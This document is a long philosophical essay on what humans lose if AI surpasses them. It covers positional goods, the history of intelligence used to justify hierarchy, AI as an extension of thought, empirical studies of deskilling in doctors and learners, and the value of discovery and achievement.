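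If machines turn out to be agents, the jet comparison fails, but the two cases about Go players still stand because they involve only people. A machine that acts for reasons and plays better Go would be like a stronger human rival, and champions have always faced the possibility of meeting one. Being the most intelligent might also be worth nothing to a machine. *Artificial achievements* points out that if achievements get their value from distinctively human capacities, as Bradford holds, a machine's achievements might have no value at all.

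The comparison with Bolt has another limit, which would remain even if machines were certainly not agents. People watch Bolt for the running itself, but they often pay for thinking because they want the answer, which a machine with no inner life can supply. Karlan worries less about humans losing first place than about machines displacing people from activities in which they could have achieved something. Machines could take away those opportunities without being better than the best human.

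### Distinctively and uniquely human

Someone might object that no longer being the best at reasoning is a different kind of loss from losing a race, because until recently people believed that nothing else could reason as they do.

Karlan answers that this misunderstands perfectionism. On this theory, people should develop the capacities that are essentially or distinctively human, which need not be unique to humans. A capacity is distinctive of a species if it is central to how its members live, even if other species have it too. Wolves, for example, are distinctively pack hunters, although lions and killer whales also hunt in groups. A wolf that never learned to hunt with others would be missing something important in a wolf's life, whether or not any other species hunted that way.

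Karlan imagines that we discover an alien species that can exercise its rational will just as humans do. He finds it hard to see why this would make it any less worthwhile for humans to perfect theirs, and he thinks the same is true of a machine that humans have designed. Such a discovery or invention would end human uniqueness, but it wouldn't change what is central to human life, because that depends on humans.

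His aliens are humanity's equals, though, and the worry is about superiors. The conclusion seems to hold even if the aliens are far better at reasoning than we are. A woman deciding whether to leave her job exercises her judgment as fully as before, even if an alien could have reached a wiser decision in a second. She may have more reason to ask the alien for advice, but the theory measures how far she has developed a human capacity, which doesn't depend on the alien's ability.

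The step from "uniquely" to "distinctively" is sound, but it leaves perfectionists with the harder problem of choosing which capacities matter. Digestion is as essential to humans as reasoning, yet nobody thinks that a good life consists in excellent digestion. Aristotle excluded digestion by asking what was peculiar to humans. A perfectionist who gives up uniqueness can no longer use that test and needs other grounds for favoring reason and the will, perhaps that people use them to direct everything else they do. Such grounds are available, and none of them depends on humans ranking first.

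### Whether a species can hold a positional good

The value of rank may come from its being a positional good, rather than from anything perfectionism can explain. Economists and philosophers use the term "positional good" for something whose worth to its holder depends on others having less of it. A university degree is partly positional. It gives a job applicant an advantage over people without one, and she loses that advantage if every other applicant gets a degree too, even though she has learned just as much. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2024) counts the loss of positional goods among the philosophical problems that AI raises, meaning goods that rely on people being the best at something, "perhaps as a species, rather than individually".

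It isn't obvious that a species can hold such a good, and the answer depends largely on what the position is supposed to provide. One benefit can be first claim on something scarce. Humans' lead over other animals has worked this way, since it is a large part of why people farm the land and wolves live at its edges. A species can clearly hold that kind of advantage, but its value is instrumental, and a more intelligent rival threatens it only by competing for the same things. The distant aliens do not compete with us for farmland. Machines might compete with people for jobs or electricity, but they would not have to be more intelligent than humans to do that.

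A position can also provide esteem. Other animals do not admire humans for their intelligence, so any esteem humans have enjoyed as the most intelligent species has come from themselves. Self-given esteem can still be real. When a national team wins the World Cup, people who have never kicked a ball are delighted, and they feel the defeat when it loses. People may take the same sort of pride in belonging to the species that thinks best.

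Such pride would differ from most positional goods in two ways. First, positional goods usually divide people, but if machines pass everyone, no human falls behind any other human. The best student in a class is still the best student in the class. Second, when one person loses a position, another person usually gains it and benefits. If a machine that feels nothing took first place, people would lose some pride and nobody would gain any. This supports Lee's side, though it shows only that the loss is real, not that it is large.

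Leech and colleagues doubt that people can recover the loss by shutting machines out. They argue that banning two-legged robots from footraces would solve only part of the problem, because the runners would still be replaceable. This seems right about work that people do for its results. A translator who keeps her job only because the law forbids her employer to use software may well feel that her work is pointless. The argument is much less convincing for races, because cars and horses could have replaced runners long ago. Chess players have had longer than Go players to get used to being outplayed by machines. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* observes that no grandmaster has been able to beat a chess engine for decades, and that people still find it worth asking what value there is in playing.

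### Most people were never the best

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes in *Machines of Loving Grace* that most people are not the best in the world at anything, and that "it doesn't seem to bother them particularly much". He plays video games and bikes up mountains, and hardly minds that other people are far better at both. He concludes that it is probably a mistake to think a task is meaningless just because an AI could do it better.

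Amodei runs a company that builds these machines, so he has an interest in finding this reassuring, but his observation is hard to deny. Most people already know somebody who is better than they are at the thing they do best. If only the best could find their activities worthwhile, almost everyone who ever lived would have been wasting their time, and children would have no reason to take piano lessons.

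The argument is weaker for people like Lee, who played to win, whereas Amodei does not bike to be the fastest. People who mind coming second are probably more likely than others to become champions, and most people's calm about rank is little evidence of how those few should feel. Still, there are few such people, and they lost only their own place at the top of a field.

Amodei's examples also leave open whether the rank of the whole species matters. An amateur astronomer might not mind that professionals know far more than he does, but still like the fact that people are working out how galaxies form. He might feel that he shares in humanity's first place, as a fan shares in a team's victory. Amodei's observation does not show that the astronomer would be just as content if machines did all of that work. Still, it means that anyone who says first place matters has to explain why it should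 matter for the species when it matters so little to most of its members.

Amodei notes that people who are not the best can still contribute today through comparative advantage. A lawyer who types faster than her assistant still gains by employing him, because her time is worth more in court. Amodei thinks this will keep people employed for a while, but that in the long run AI will become so broadly effective and cheap that comparative advantage will no longer protect their jobs. He agrees that people could lose something serious, but he thinks it would be their usefulness, and he finds this economic question harder than the question of meaning.

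In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei repeated that people can have a purpose without being the best at anything, and added that society needs "to break the link between the generation of economic value and self-worth". He says society might handle this transition badly, so the earlier essay's cheerful remarks about video games are not his whole view.

### Who has used intellectual rank, and for what

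Talk of "humanity's" first place also hides how people have ranked one another by intellect and used the ranking to decide who should rule. Stephen Cave's *The Problem with Intelligence* (2020) traces this history back to ancient Greece. Plato wanted philosophers to be kings, which Cave notes was a radical proposal. Aristotle went further in the *Politics*, claiming that some people are marked out from birth to rule and others to obey, depending on their capacity for reason. He thought that men had more of this capacity than women, and that a person who lacked it was "a slave by nature". Cave notes that Aristotle was defending the arrangements he lived under.

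For most of the next two thousand years, Europeans cared more about piety than cleverness, and kings claimed their thrones by inheritance or from God. Cave dates the change to the seventeenth century, when republicans wanted to replace hereditary rulers with a "natural aristocracy" of virtue and talent, and colonial powers wanted a justification for conquest. Aristotle's argument suited both. Europeans could claim that colonized peoples had inferior minds and were unfit to govern themselves, and so present taking their land as a duty. The Victorian clergyman Frederic Farrar defended the extermination of peoples who, he said, had added nothing to the world's knowledge.

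Scientists then tried to put numbers on the ranking by measuring skulls, but that effort had collapsed by the middle of the nineteenth century. Francis Galton, who invented the term "eugenics", argued that the poor were poor because they were less intelligent, and that society should discourage them from having children. In 1905 the French psychologist Alfred Binet devised a test to find pupils who needed special education. American psychologists in the eugenics movement turned it into a way of ranking everyone, and during the First World War they gave intelligence tests to 1.75 million army recruits. One of these psychologists, Carl Brigham, used the results to rank races, with "Nordic" people at the top. He later admitted that the analysis was baseless, but by then it had contributed to racial segregation and much stricter immigration laws.

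This history gives us a reason to distrust the feeling that being the most intelligent matters enormously, since for centuries the people who said so most confidently were the ones who gained from it. It does not prove that intellectual rank has no value in itself. People have also used religion and beauty to justify cruelty, and that does not make either worthless. Nor does Cave conclude that intelligence is unreal or impossible to measure. He does dispute the claim, in a 2014 article by Stephen Hawking and three other scientists, that everything civilization has to offer is a product of human intelligence. In the eighteenth century, people would have given more credit to hard work and thrift. Even Galton thought that high achievement took zeal and industry as well as ability.

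Cave writes that people who owe their privileges to a claim of superior intelligence must either hand those privileges to more intelligent machines or give up the principle that intelligence justifies privilege. Most people have already given it up, at least officially. No democracy gives physicists extra votes, and a judge may not settle a property dispute in favor of whoever has the higher IQ. If superior intelligence does not entitle one person to rule another, it does not entitle a machine to rule people either, though a machine could still take power without being entitled to it.

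Cave also uses this history to explain who worries about superintelligence, meaning AI far more intelligent than any human. He cites the researcher Kate Crawford, who remarked in 2016 that the loudest voices on its dangers were affluent white men, and suggests that they fear losing a position long justified by their supposed intellectual superiority. He thinks others might be less concerned because people who claim to be superior already oppress them. But Crawford's remark was about the people who were heard most, and the worry has since spread. Amodei reported in 2026 that the public seemed very concerned about AI risks, more so than policymakers. Even if Cave is right about the motives, a privileged person's fear of losing control can be well founded.

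In *Humanity without superiority*, Schneider follows the theorist Sylvia Wynter in arguing that colonial societies defined humanity by its superiority to people they counted as less than human. Schneider therefore considers it dangerous to base human value on superiority, and also risky now that machines are catching up. Schneider compares this to tying Christian faith to a particular reading of Genesis, which Augustine warned against because a new fact might overturn that reading. Many English readers in the nineteenth century had tied their faith to such a reading, and some lost it when they read Darwin.

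Schneider argues instead that people have value because they have value to themselves and to one another: "We matter because we matter." This argument is circular, and it would not persuade anyone who doubted that people matter. But people would still have this kind of value if machines became more intelligent than them, just as a daughter matters no less to her father when a computer can do her homework.

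### Whether machines would spread power

Some people go further and welcome the loss of first place because they think it would make society more equal. Turing's jokes about frightened intellectuals are more pointed when read with this view in mind. In a 1947 lecture to the London Mathematical Society, he divided the people who would work with a planned computer into "masters", who would write its instructions, and "servants", who would feed it cards. He expected the machine to take over both jobs in time. The masters were liable to lose theirs because people could hand a technique over to the machine once it became routine. In a report the following year, he wrote that intellectual people "have more to lose" than others if humans turn out to have rivals.

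Turing may have meant these passages as satire with a serious purpose, hoping that machines would turn intellectuals into ordinary people and so reduce their power over everyone else. The evidence is indirect, since he predicted this change without quite saying he wanted it. But he did imagine people owning the machines privately. His colleague Max Newman remembered him saying that proud owners would one day repeat the funny things their machines had said that morning, the way parents repeat what their small children say.

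Michael Young, the British sociologist who coined the word "meritocracy" in 1958, meant it as a criticism. He thought that a society that rewards the smartest and most skillful turns success into a virtue, and that its elite are often intolerant and too competitive. A recent essay in First Things, *AI as Liberation*, applies this criticism to AI. It imagines a young doctor who thinks of herself mainly as the graduate of a famous medical school, and who then encounters software that can diagnose a scan in seconds. *AI as Liberation* argues that although she may lose some prestige, she will gain something better because she will have to find her worth outside her career, and it recommends that she look for it in religion.

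This may be good advice for the doctor, but it concerns only her self-image, and meritocracy also distributes money and influence. Cheap machine intelligence would certainly reduce what people can earn by being clever, but the money could go to whoever owns the machines rather than to people who are less clever.

Amodei can imagine AI leading to personal fortunes well into the trillions of dollars. At the height of the Gilded Age, John D. Rockefeller's fortune came to about 2% of US economic output. The same share today would be about $600 billion, and Amodei put Elon Musk's fortune at roughly $700 billion before most of AI's economic effects had arrived. Karlan worries that wealthy people, who are already more likely to get the training that great achievements require, will pull further ahead if they also get the best AI.

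An elite of owners might be harder to join than an elite of graduates. Meritocracy has never been as open as its admirers say, but a clever child from a poor family can sometimes pass an exam and become a doctor. Being clever does not help anyone inherit shares in an AI company. If intelligence stops being scarce, that child loses one of the few advantages she could have despite her parents' poverty. Turing's picture of a machine in every home would avoid much of this, but only if people owned their machines, since a company can end a subscriber's access to its chatbot.

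Amodei thinks democracy depends on the economy needing the population as a whole. Ordinary people can make demands of a government partly because they can stop working, and a strike would have little effect if machines did the work. A cleaner who never had any intellectual rank would lose this leverage just as a professor would.

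## The view that AI extends human thinking as earlier tools did

Many people see AI as a tool for thinking, like paper or a calculator, whereas the positions so far treat it as a rival that overtakes humans. Nobody says that paper has overtaken humans at remembering things. If they are right, the most capable thinker is a person using AI, and humans have remained the most capable thinkers by improving their tools.

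The main argument for this view is historical. Writing took over much of the work of memory, and printing took over the copying of books. Calculators took over arithmetic, and computers replaced clerks who did calculations for a living. These inventions had critics. In a 1492 essay, the German abbot Johannes Trithemius urged monks to keep copying books by hand, though he later had the essay printed. After each invention, people could do more than before, so it seems reasonable to expect the same of AI.

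Psychologists use the term "cognitive offloading" for doing something physical, such as writing a list, to reduce the mental work a task takes. Boyd writes in *Offloading Ourselves*, the founding document of an AI ethics council at the American Enterprise Institute, that the practice is as old as the stylus and tablet. How reassuring this history is depends on why offloading has turned out well and whether the same reasons apply to AI.

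### What Thamus got right

In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells a story in which the Egyptian god Theuth shows King Thamus his inventions, including numbers, geometry and letters. Theuth promises that letters will make the Egyptians wiser and improve their memories. Thamus expects the opposite, because people who trust in writing "will not practice their memory" (Perseus Digital Library translation). He says Theuth has found an elixir "not of memory, but of reminding". He adds that pupils will read a great deal without instruction, so they will seem to know many things while remaining mostly ignorant.

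Thamus was probably right about memory, though people often tell this story as a joke about critics of technology, since we know of his complaint only because Plato wrote it down. Vallier, in *On the Noble Uses of AI*, accepts that writing hurts our memory and adds that nobody wants people to stop writing. Thamus left out everything else that people would do with it. For example, a reader can lay two histories side by side and notice that they disagree, which is very hard to do with two recitations. People lost a skill and gained something they valued more, so anyone who uses this precedent to defend AI should expect people to lose skills to AI too.

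Socrates adds that written words look intelligent, but if you question them, "they always say only one and the same thing". A chatbot doesn't have this defect, because a student who can't follow its explanation can ask for another. But it also makes a false appearance of wisdom easier to keep up, because a pupil can use it to answer the teacher's questions, which would defeat someone who had only learned a speech from a scroll.

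Amodei applies the argument about ability to meaning as well. In *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, Lederman (2026) quotes his suggestion that hunter-gatherers might have imagined life "meaningless without hunting" and our well-fed society "devoid of purpose". Most of us don't see our lives that way. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, similarly expects future jobs to look as "fake" to us as ours would to a subsistence farmer, but to feel important to the people who do them.

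This is a fair warning against trusting our first reaction to an unfamiliar way of life. It is weaker evidence that the hunters lost nothing, because the people who say they are content without hunting have never lived by it. Vallier borrows John Stuart Mill's test for comparing two pleasures, which is to ask people who know both, and few office workers know what it is like to live by hunting. The people who gave up hunting also had fields to work, and nothing else on Earth could farm as well as they could, so we can learn little from their experience about a change in which something else can do the new work too.

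### Otto's notebook

A bolder version of the view is that a tool can be part of someone's mind. Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, use the example of Tetris, a video game in which players rotate falling shapes to fit them into gaps. Rotating a shape in one's head takes about 1,000 milliseconds, but choosing the button and letting the computer rotate it takes about 300. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit, not just to place it. If a chip in a player's brain did the rotating, we would call it part of their thinking. Clark and Chalmers see no reason to treat the button differently just because it is outside the skull.

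Their best-known example concerns memory. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he learns in a notebook that he carries everywhere. He looks up the address and goes to 53rd Street too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the notebook plays the same role for him as memory does for her.

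Clark and Chalmers list four features that make Otto's case convincing. Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it would be relevant, he can easily get the information in it, he accepts that information automatically, and it is there because he consciously endorsed it in the past. They are unsure whether a belief needs the fourth feature. In 1998 they thought the internet would probably lack several of these features.

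A chatbot on a phone does better on the first two. Some people always have one in their pocket and consult it before doing almost anything. But its answers are usually new to the person who asks, so nobody endorsed them beforehand, and accepting them automatically would often be unwise. Otto can trust his notebook because he wrote it, but asking an AI whether to take a job is closer to consulting an adviser. Boyd calls this "cognitive outsourcing" and points out that it used to require trusting other people.

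Clark and Chalmers might accept the comparison, since they allow that in an unusually interdependent couple, one partner's memory could be part of the other's mind. But it would be odd to conclude from this that the partners are equally clever. If everything an AI works out counts as its user's thinking, then AI can never overtake humans, but the same reasoning implies that every client is as good at law as their lawyer.

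The theory also affects what counts as losing a skill. Clark and Chalmers say that taking away such a tool lowers a person's competence just as removing part of the brain would. On that account, a woman who can't do long division without a calculator still has the ability to divide, as long as she has the calculator with her. One objection is that real thinking has to be portable. Clark and Chalmers partly accept this, but reply that the tool only has to be reliably available, and that people also temporarily lose mental abilities when they are asleep or drunk. They add that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. If so, a company that withdraws a chatbot its users depend on might be doing them something like an injury.

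### Writing, calculators and a proof that an AI found

Earlier tools are a better guide to AI if we can say what they had in common. It seems to have mattered whether the user set the tool's aim, whether anyone could check the result, whether a higher task remained for people, and whether the old skill survived.

Writing does well on nearly all of these. The writer decides what to write down, and a reader can compare the text with another copy or with what they already know. People still had to do the thinking, and they did more of it because they could now build on arguments too long for anyone to remember. The skill that writing replaced, memorizing long texts, did fade. Few people today could recite an epic poem, but few need to, and actors still learn long parts.

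The pocket calculator does even better, because it does nothing until someone presses the keys, and a shopper who gets a total of $4,000 for three loaves of bread knows something has gone wrong. The user also has to do the harder part. A pupil working out how many buses 130 children need for a trip has to realize that she should divide by the number of seats on each bus and round up. A calculator could never learn to do that, because its makers fixed its functions at the factory.

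Even before modern AI, computers did not fit this pattern neatly. Mathematicians proved the four-color theorem in 1976 with a computer's help, and Vallier notes that no human could have checked all the cases. But people had devised the strategy that reduced the problem to those cases, so they understood why checking them would prove the theorem.

An AI agent pursues a goal through many steps that it chooses itself. Suppose a mathematician gives an agent a conjecture in the evening and finds a proof the next morning. She set the aim in the sense that she chose the problem, but the agent decided which intermediate results to look for and when to abandon one approach for another. Those decisions are a large part of mathematics, so she commissioned the proof rather than using a tool to find it.

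Mathematicians can still check the proof fairly well in this case if the agent writes it in Lean, as with the Riemann hypothesis. However, checking a proof used to require understanding it. Mathematicians now know that the hypothesis is true, but they do not yet understand the proof.

Most work has no equivalent of Lean. Software teams can at least run their programs, but *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) describes a concern that they are losing shared understanding of the systems they build. Boyd gives the military example of Maven, a US system that uses AI to identify targets while a person decides whether to fire. News reports suggest that the operator has nowhere near enough time to verify the AI's information, and Boyd concludes that the design reduces the person to "a button-pusher".

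AI differs from the calculator most in the work it leaves for people. Vallier wants people to hand over tedious, repetitive thinking and keep the judgment. He compares a patient who does whatever an AI recommends with one who reads the research it finds and takes her questions to a doctor. This is good advice when the work can be divided that way. But finding a proof is not drudgery, and nothing limits an AI to the tedious part of the work. Mathematicians could turn to choosing problems and inventing concepts, but the system that found the proof may also be able to suggest the next conjecture, and its successor may do it better.

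People still have plenty to do. In Epoch AI's tests, models were weak at open-ended work and had trouble picking out the key findings. AI will look much more like an earlier tool if these weaknesses last for decades than if engineers fix them next year.

It is too early to know whether mathematicians who rely on such agents will still be able to prove things themselves. Students have usually learned by proving what others had already proved, and they could keep doing so, just as children still learn arithmetic. Research on other skills gives some idea of whether people keep practicing.

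### Calculators in the classroom

*The Calculator Question* (Cavanagh, 2008) describes the old worry that calculators would be crutches that kept students from mastering the basics. A Brookings review (2016) refers to more than 120 studies that compared students who used calculators with students who followed the same curriculum without them. Three meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, generally agree that calculators did not harm paper-and-pencil skills and that they improved students' attitudes toward math (Hembree and Dessart, mid-1980s; Smith, 1997; Ellington, 2003).

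This is good evidence for the precedent, but little of it covers the students people worry about most, children still learning basic arithmetic. Fewer than 20% of the studies in Ellington's meta-analysis included students in fourth grade or below. Cavanagh reports a Vanderbilt University study of elementary students in which using a calculator either helped or made no difference, depending on their prior knowledge of multiplication facts.

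Vallier says calculators did weaken people's mental arithmetic. This is compatible with the meta-analyses, because they cover written work by students who were still being taught math. Calculators may have done little harm partly because schools made children practice without them.

### Doctors before and after AI

The most discussed evidence on AI and deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors called endoscopists inspect the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some equipment now includes AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centers that introduced such software in late 2021 and used it only on certain days. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software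 arrived and the three months after. The 19 endoscopists, who had almost 28 years of experience on average, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the software arrived and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterward.

A drop of six percentage points in three months is startling for doctors with that much practice, and there are reasons to doubt that they had lost skill. Poland suspended its national screening program in January 2022, which let the centers take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of procedures almost doubled. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but the patients may have differed in other ways. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy hardly changed. The doctors might well have hurried with so many more procedures to do, and Zhou (2025) notes in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that the study did not report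 how long they took to withdraw the camera, which can affect how much they find.

Perhaps the best reason for doubt is that even when using the AI, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower share than before it was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefits of AI by comparing it with doctors whose skills it had already weakened. But the rate would also have fallen if the later patients simply had fewer adenomas.

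Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no deskilling. They followed 13 endoscopists in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and recorded how often each doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters. Among the less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, the final rate was about the same as the first. The experienced doctors' rate stayed between 26.7% and 28.3%.

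The Norwegian result is reassuring but far from conclusive. Three of the seven less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The experienced doctors got no measurable help from the AI, so they may never have come to rely on it. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial from October 2025, describes a longer study by Okumura and colleagues that covered more than 4,700 matched cases over three years at a single center. The doctors' detection without AI did not decline, and those who were already good at finding adenomas improved. The research team included developers of the software.

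Aviation has a longer record of automation. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots made simple mistakes, the aircraft stalled, and all 228 people on board died. Vallier blames skills that had weakened from disuse, though he also says that automation has made flying far safer. Giving up a skill can therefore be worthwhile in ordinary conditions even if people badly need it in an emergency.

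*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) concludes that people working with AI are often more capable than before, but may lose some of their ability to work without it. The only evidence it found for such a loss was the contested Polish study, the example of aviation, and some small or correlational findings. Most evidence from earlier technologies suggested that unaided ability would not decline.

AI can deskill people without surpassing them. At Zhou's hospital, doctors found adenomas in 40.1% of patients when they used AI and 41.8% when they didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Such a system has not surpassed the doctors, but they could still become less watchful if they expected it to catch what they missed. In an experiment that Budzyń and colleagues cite, doctors moved their eyes less when AI helped them. People can also improve after AI surpasses them. Go professionals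 made better decisions after machines became the best players, and chess players train with engines they have no hope of beating.

### Students and other learners

Learners may have more to lose than experts, because they might never acquire a skill at all. The best-known study, *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna et al., 2025), was small. It used electroencephalography (EEG) to record the electrical brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays. According to *PAUSE* (2026), participants who used ChatGPT showed the weakest connectivity across brain networks for memory and attention, felt the least ownership of their essays, and had trouble recalling what they had written. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* adds that these participants remained less engaged when they later wrote without ChatGPT, but that only 18 people took part in that last session.

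Kosmyna and colleagues call the effect "cognitive debt". Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) argue in a commentary on the study that its results could be interpreted more conservatively. Weaker brain activity during a task is not in itself a loss of ability. Someone who takes the bus uses their legs less than someone who walks, but can still walk. Only the last session gives evidence about what people could do afterward, and its 18 participants are too few to settle the question.

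*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports larger randomized experiments, with 1,222 people in all. In one, 354 people worked on fraction problems. Some had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12 problems and lost it without warning for the last three. They solved 57% of those three and skipped 20%, while people who had never had the AI solved 74% and skipped 11%.

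The way the researchers excluded people probably widened this gap. They dropped participants who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, which removed 43 people from the group without AI but only six from the group that could get answers from it. For a second experiment, they recruited 667 people and screened them with a test beforehand. The gap shrank, to 71% versus 77%, and the difference in skipping could have been due to chance.

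How people used the AI seems to matter. In the second experiment, 61% of those who had it said they mostly asked for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. People who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the group without AI. But participants chose how to use it, and the few who said they had not used it at all solved 89%. They had practiced much as the group without AI had, so their higher score presumably reflects differences between the people themselves. Such differences may also partly explain why those who asked for answers did badly.

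Fifteen minutes is too short a time to forget how to subtract fractions. People who had the AI got less practice and may have lost some patience. Some may not have tried, since correct answers earned them nothing. The effect might be gone by the next day, or it might build up over years of use.

*PAUSE* describes an analysis of 3.2 million interactions with adaptive tutoring software over ten years. After ChatGPT came out, students spent much less time on the kinds of problems that AI could do for them, and they later did worse on supervised tests of what they remembered.

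Other studies suggest that doing good work with an AI is a poor guide to what someone has learned. *Brainrot* (2026) reports a trial in which almost 1,000 business consultants did better at data science tasks with AI than without it. It also reports an experiment by Shen and Tamkin with 52 novice programmers. Those who had AI were not significantly faster, and afterward they were worse at understanding concepts and finding errors in code. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked an AI for help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 a minute on their own, compared with 3.86 for people who had not asked. Those who asked had chosen to, so they may have been weaker to begin with. Even so, their scores with the AI overstated what they could do without it.

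Software designed for teaching ought to do better, and some evidence suggests it does. Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Bastani and colleagues, in which high school students who practiced math with GPT-4 did worse when they later worked without it. A version set up as a tutor to support students' own work reduced the harm but did not remove it. Liu and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Barcaui, which found that undergraduates who had used AI in their coursework had a lasting drop in performance.

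People's existing skills also seem to matter. The better endoscopists learned most in Okumura's study, and at Vanderbilt, whether calculators helped students depended on what they already knew. AI may do more to extend existing skills than to help people acquire new ones. The less experienced doctors in Norway are a partial exception, since they were the ones who found more polyps with the AI, but they did not keep the gain.

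### Findings that would put AI with earlier tools

Many of these studies compare people with their earlier selves, or with others who chose differently. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) proposes a stricter measure, the skilling effect, written λ_t. Roughly, it is:

λ_t = (how well people decide without AI at time t, after using it repeatedly) − (how well they would have decided at time t if they had never used it)

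A negative value suggests deskilling, and a positive one that people have learned something from AI. The Polish doctors' 28.4% came from an earlier period with different patients, so it is a poor estimate of what they would have found in early 2022 if they had never had the software.

*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) sketches a study that could provide better evidence. An employer would give teams an AI checking tool in random order, so that at any time some had used it for longer than others. Researchers could plant errors in the work and count how many each team caught without the tool. They could also give randomly chosen teams extra training to replace the practice they had lost. If the training prevented a decline seen in the other teams, lack of practice was probably the cause.

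If such studies ran for years and found almost no effect on the skills of beginners or veterans, AI would be like the calculator in that respect. A moderate loss of skill would not rule out the comparison with earlier tools, since people lost some of their memory when they took up writing and thought the trade was worth it. It would then matter more whether people still directed the work and added something to it.

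The variety of people's work is one sign of whether they still set the aims when they use AI. *PAUSE* describes an experiment in which novice designers who used the image generator Midjourney often copied elements from its pictures and produced less varied designs than those who used a simple image search or no aid. If Midjourney had only carried out the designers' own ideas, their designs should have been as varied as those of the other groups.

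Researchers could test whether people add anything by comparing a person using an AI with the same AI working alone. A calculator doesn't need this test because it solves nothing without a user. If people with AI keep doing better than the AI alone, it is extending their thinking. If the AI does just as well without them, they may still value the results, but the thinking is no longer theirs. The outcome could vary by job, even with the same model. Epoch AI's staff have a model draw some of their charts and still decide what the charts are for, while the mathematician who went home for the night contributed only the question.

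## The view that discovery and being needed are the real loss

If a mathematician leaves a problem with an AI agent in the evening and the agent has a proof by morning, she has her answer, but she can no longer be the person who discovered it. Even if she doesn't mind that it is cleverer than she is, she may mind that nobody needs her to do her life's work any more. Several philosophers take this loss more seriously than the loss of rank. They think that discovering things and helping others are part of what makes life good, and that machines that do everything better could leave people few chances to do either.

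Harvey Lederman, a philosopher at the University of Texas at Austin, has written the most personal account of this worry, which first appeared on Aaronson's blog in 2025. It begins with the "fits of dread" Lederman has had about once a week since ChatGPT came out. He assumes the best case, in which AI kills no one and its benefits reach everyone, and asks whether people's lives would still be good if machines did all the work. He told one commenter that how to share the benefits was the more important practical question.

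### Discovery and the race to the South Pole

Lederman grew up believing that discovering something was one way for a life to go well, and his heroes were polar explorers. Roald Amundsen reached the South Pole in December 1911 with skis and dogsleds. Robert Falcon Scott had brought motorized sleds, but they failed, and his party hauled its own supplies the rest of the way. Scott arrived a month after Amundsen, saw the Norwegian's flag, and wrote that the pole was an "awful place" and that he had reached it "without the reward of priority". He died on the way back. In 1926 Amundsen flew over the North Pole in an airship.

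The argument for dread that Lederman draws from this has three steps:

1. Discovery is valuable in its own right, apart from what it leads to.
2. Discoveries are scarce, because nobody can be the first to see a place that someone has already seen.
3. If machines make all the remaining discoveries, no human can live a life of discovery, and people will have lost something that nothing else can replace.

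Lederman came to reject the first step because of an imaginary case. Alexander Fleming saved thousands of lives, perhaps millions, by discovering penicillin. If we learned that an alien had discovered it thousands of years earlier, we wouldn't think Fleming's life had gone any worse. Lederman concludes that a discovery matters for what it brings about, which includes the discoverer's joy, the understanding itself and the problems it solves.

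The case is convincing about being first, but that is all Fleming loses in it. He still made the discovery himself, and his patients still needed him to. Suppose instead that the alien had delivered penicillin to every hospital on Earth in 1927, a year before Fleming noticed his mold. The world would have been better off, but Fleming would have saved nobody. He could still have made the discovery independently if he hadn't heard the news, but there would have been little reason for him to do so. An AI that publishes its proofs is much more like this second alien than the first.

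So being first among all the minds in the universe seems to be worth little, as one would expect if rank has little value in itself. But the second alien could still deprive Fleming of his work's usefulness to other people and of the chance to work out something difficult when nobody can look up the answer.

### Why doing something difficult is worth anything

Gwen Bradford's account of achievement, which Karlan used to judge Lee Sedol's complaint, also explains why working something out might be good even if it benefits nobody. In *Featured Philosop-her*, a post summarizing her book *Achievement*, Bradford (2016) says that climbing a mountain is valuable even though standing on top has no value in itself. The climb is valuable because doing it competently takes reason and doing something so difficult takes will, which she understands roughly as the ability to make an effort.

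How difficult something is depends on who is doing it. Tying her shoelaces is not an achievement for Bradford, but tying his is for a man with one arm. By the same reasoning, a proof that a machine finds in seconds is just as hard for a person to find as before, and finding it is just as much of an achievement.

The account also helps explain how Scott could fail and still achieve something. Bradford's *Failure* lists reaching the South Pole among the achievements that bring about nothing beyond themselves. It explains failure through "contrastive ends", which are aims to do one thing rather than another. An elite marathon runner who aims to place fails if she finishes seventh, while a first-time runner who aims to run the whole course rather than stop and walk succeeds whatever his position. Scott aimed to arrive first rather than second, so he failed. But he did haul a sled to the South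 Pole, and Bradford holds that a failure can also be an achievement. His journey may even have been a greater achievement than Amundsen's, since hauling a sled is harder than driving dogs.

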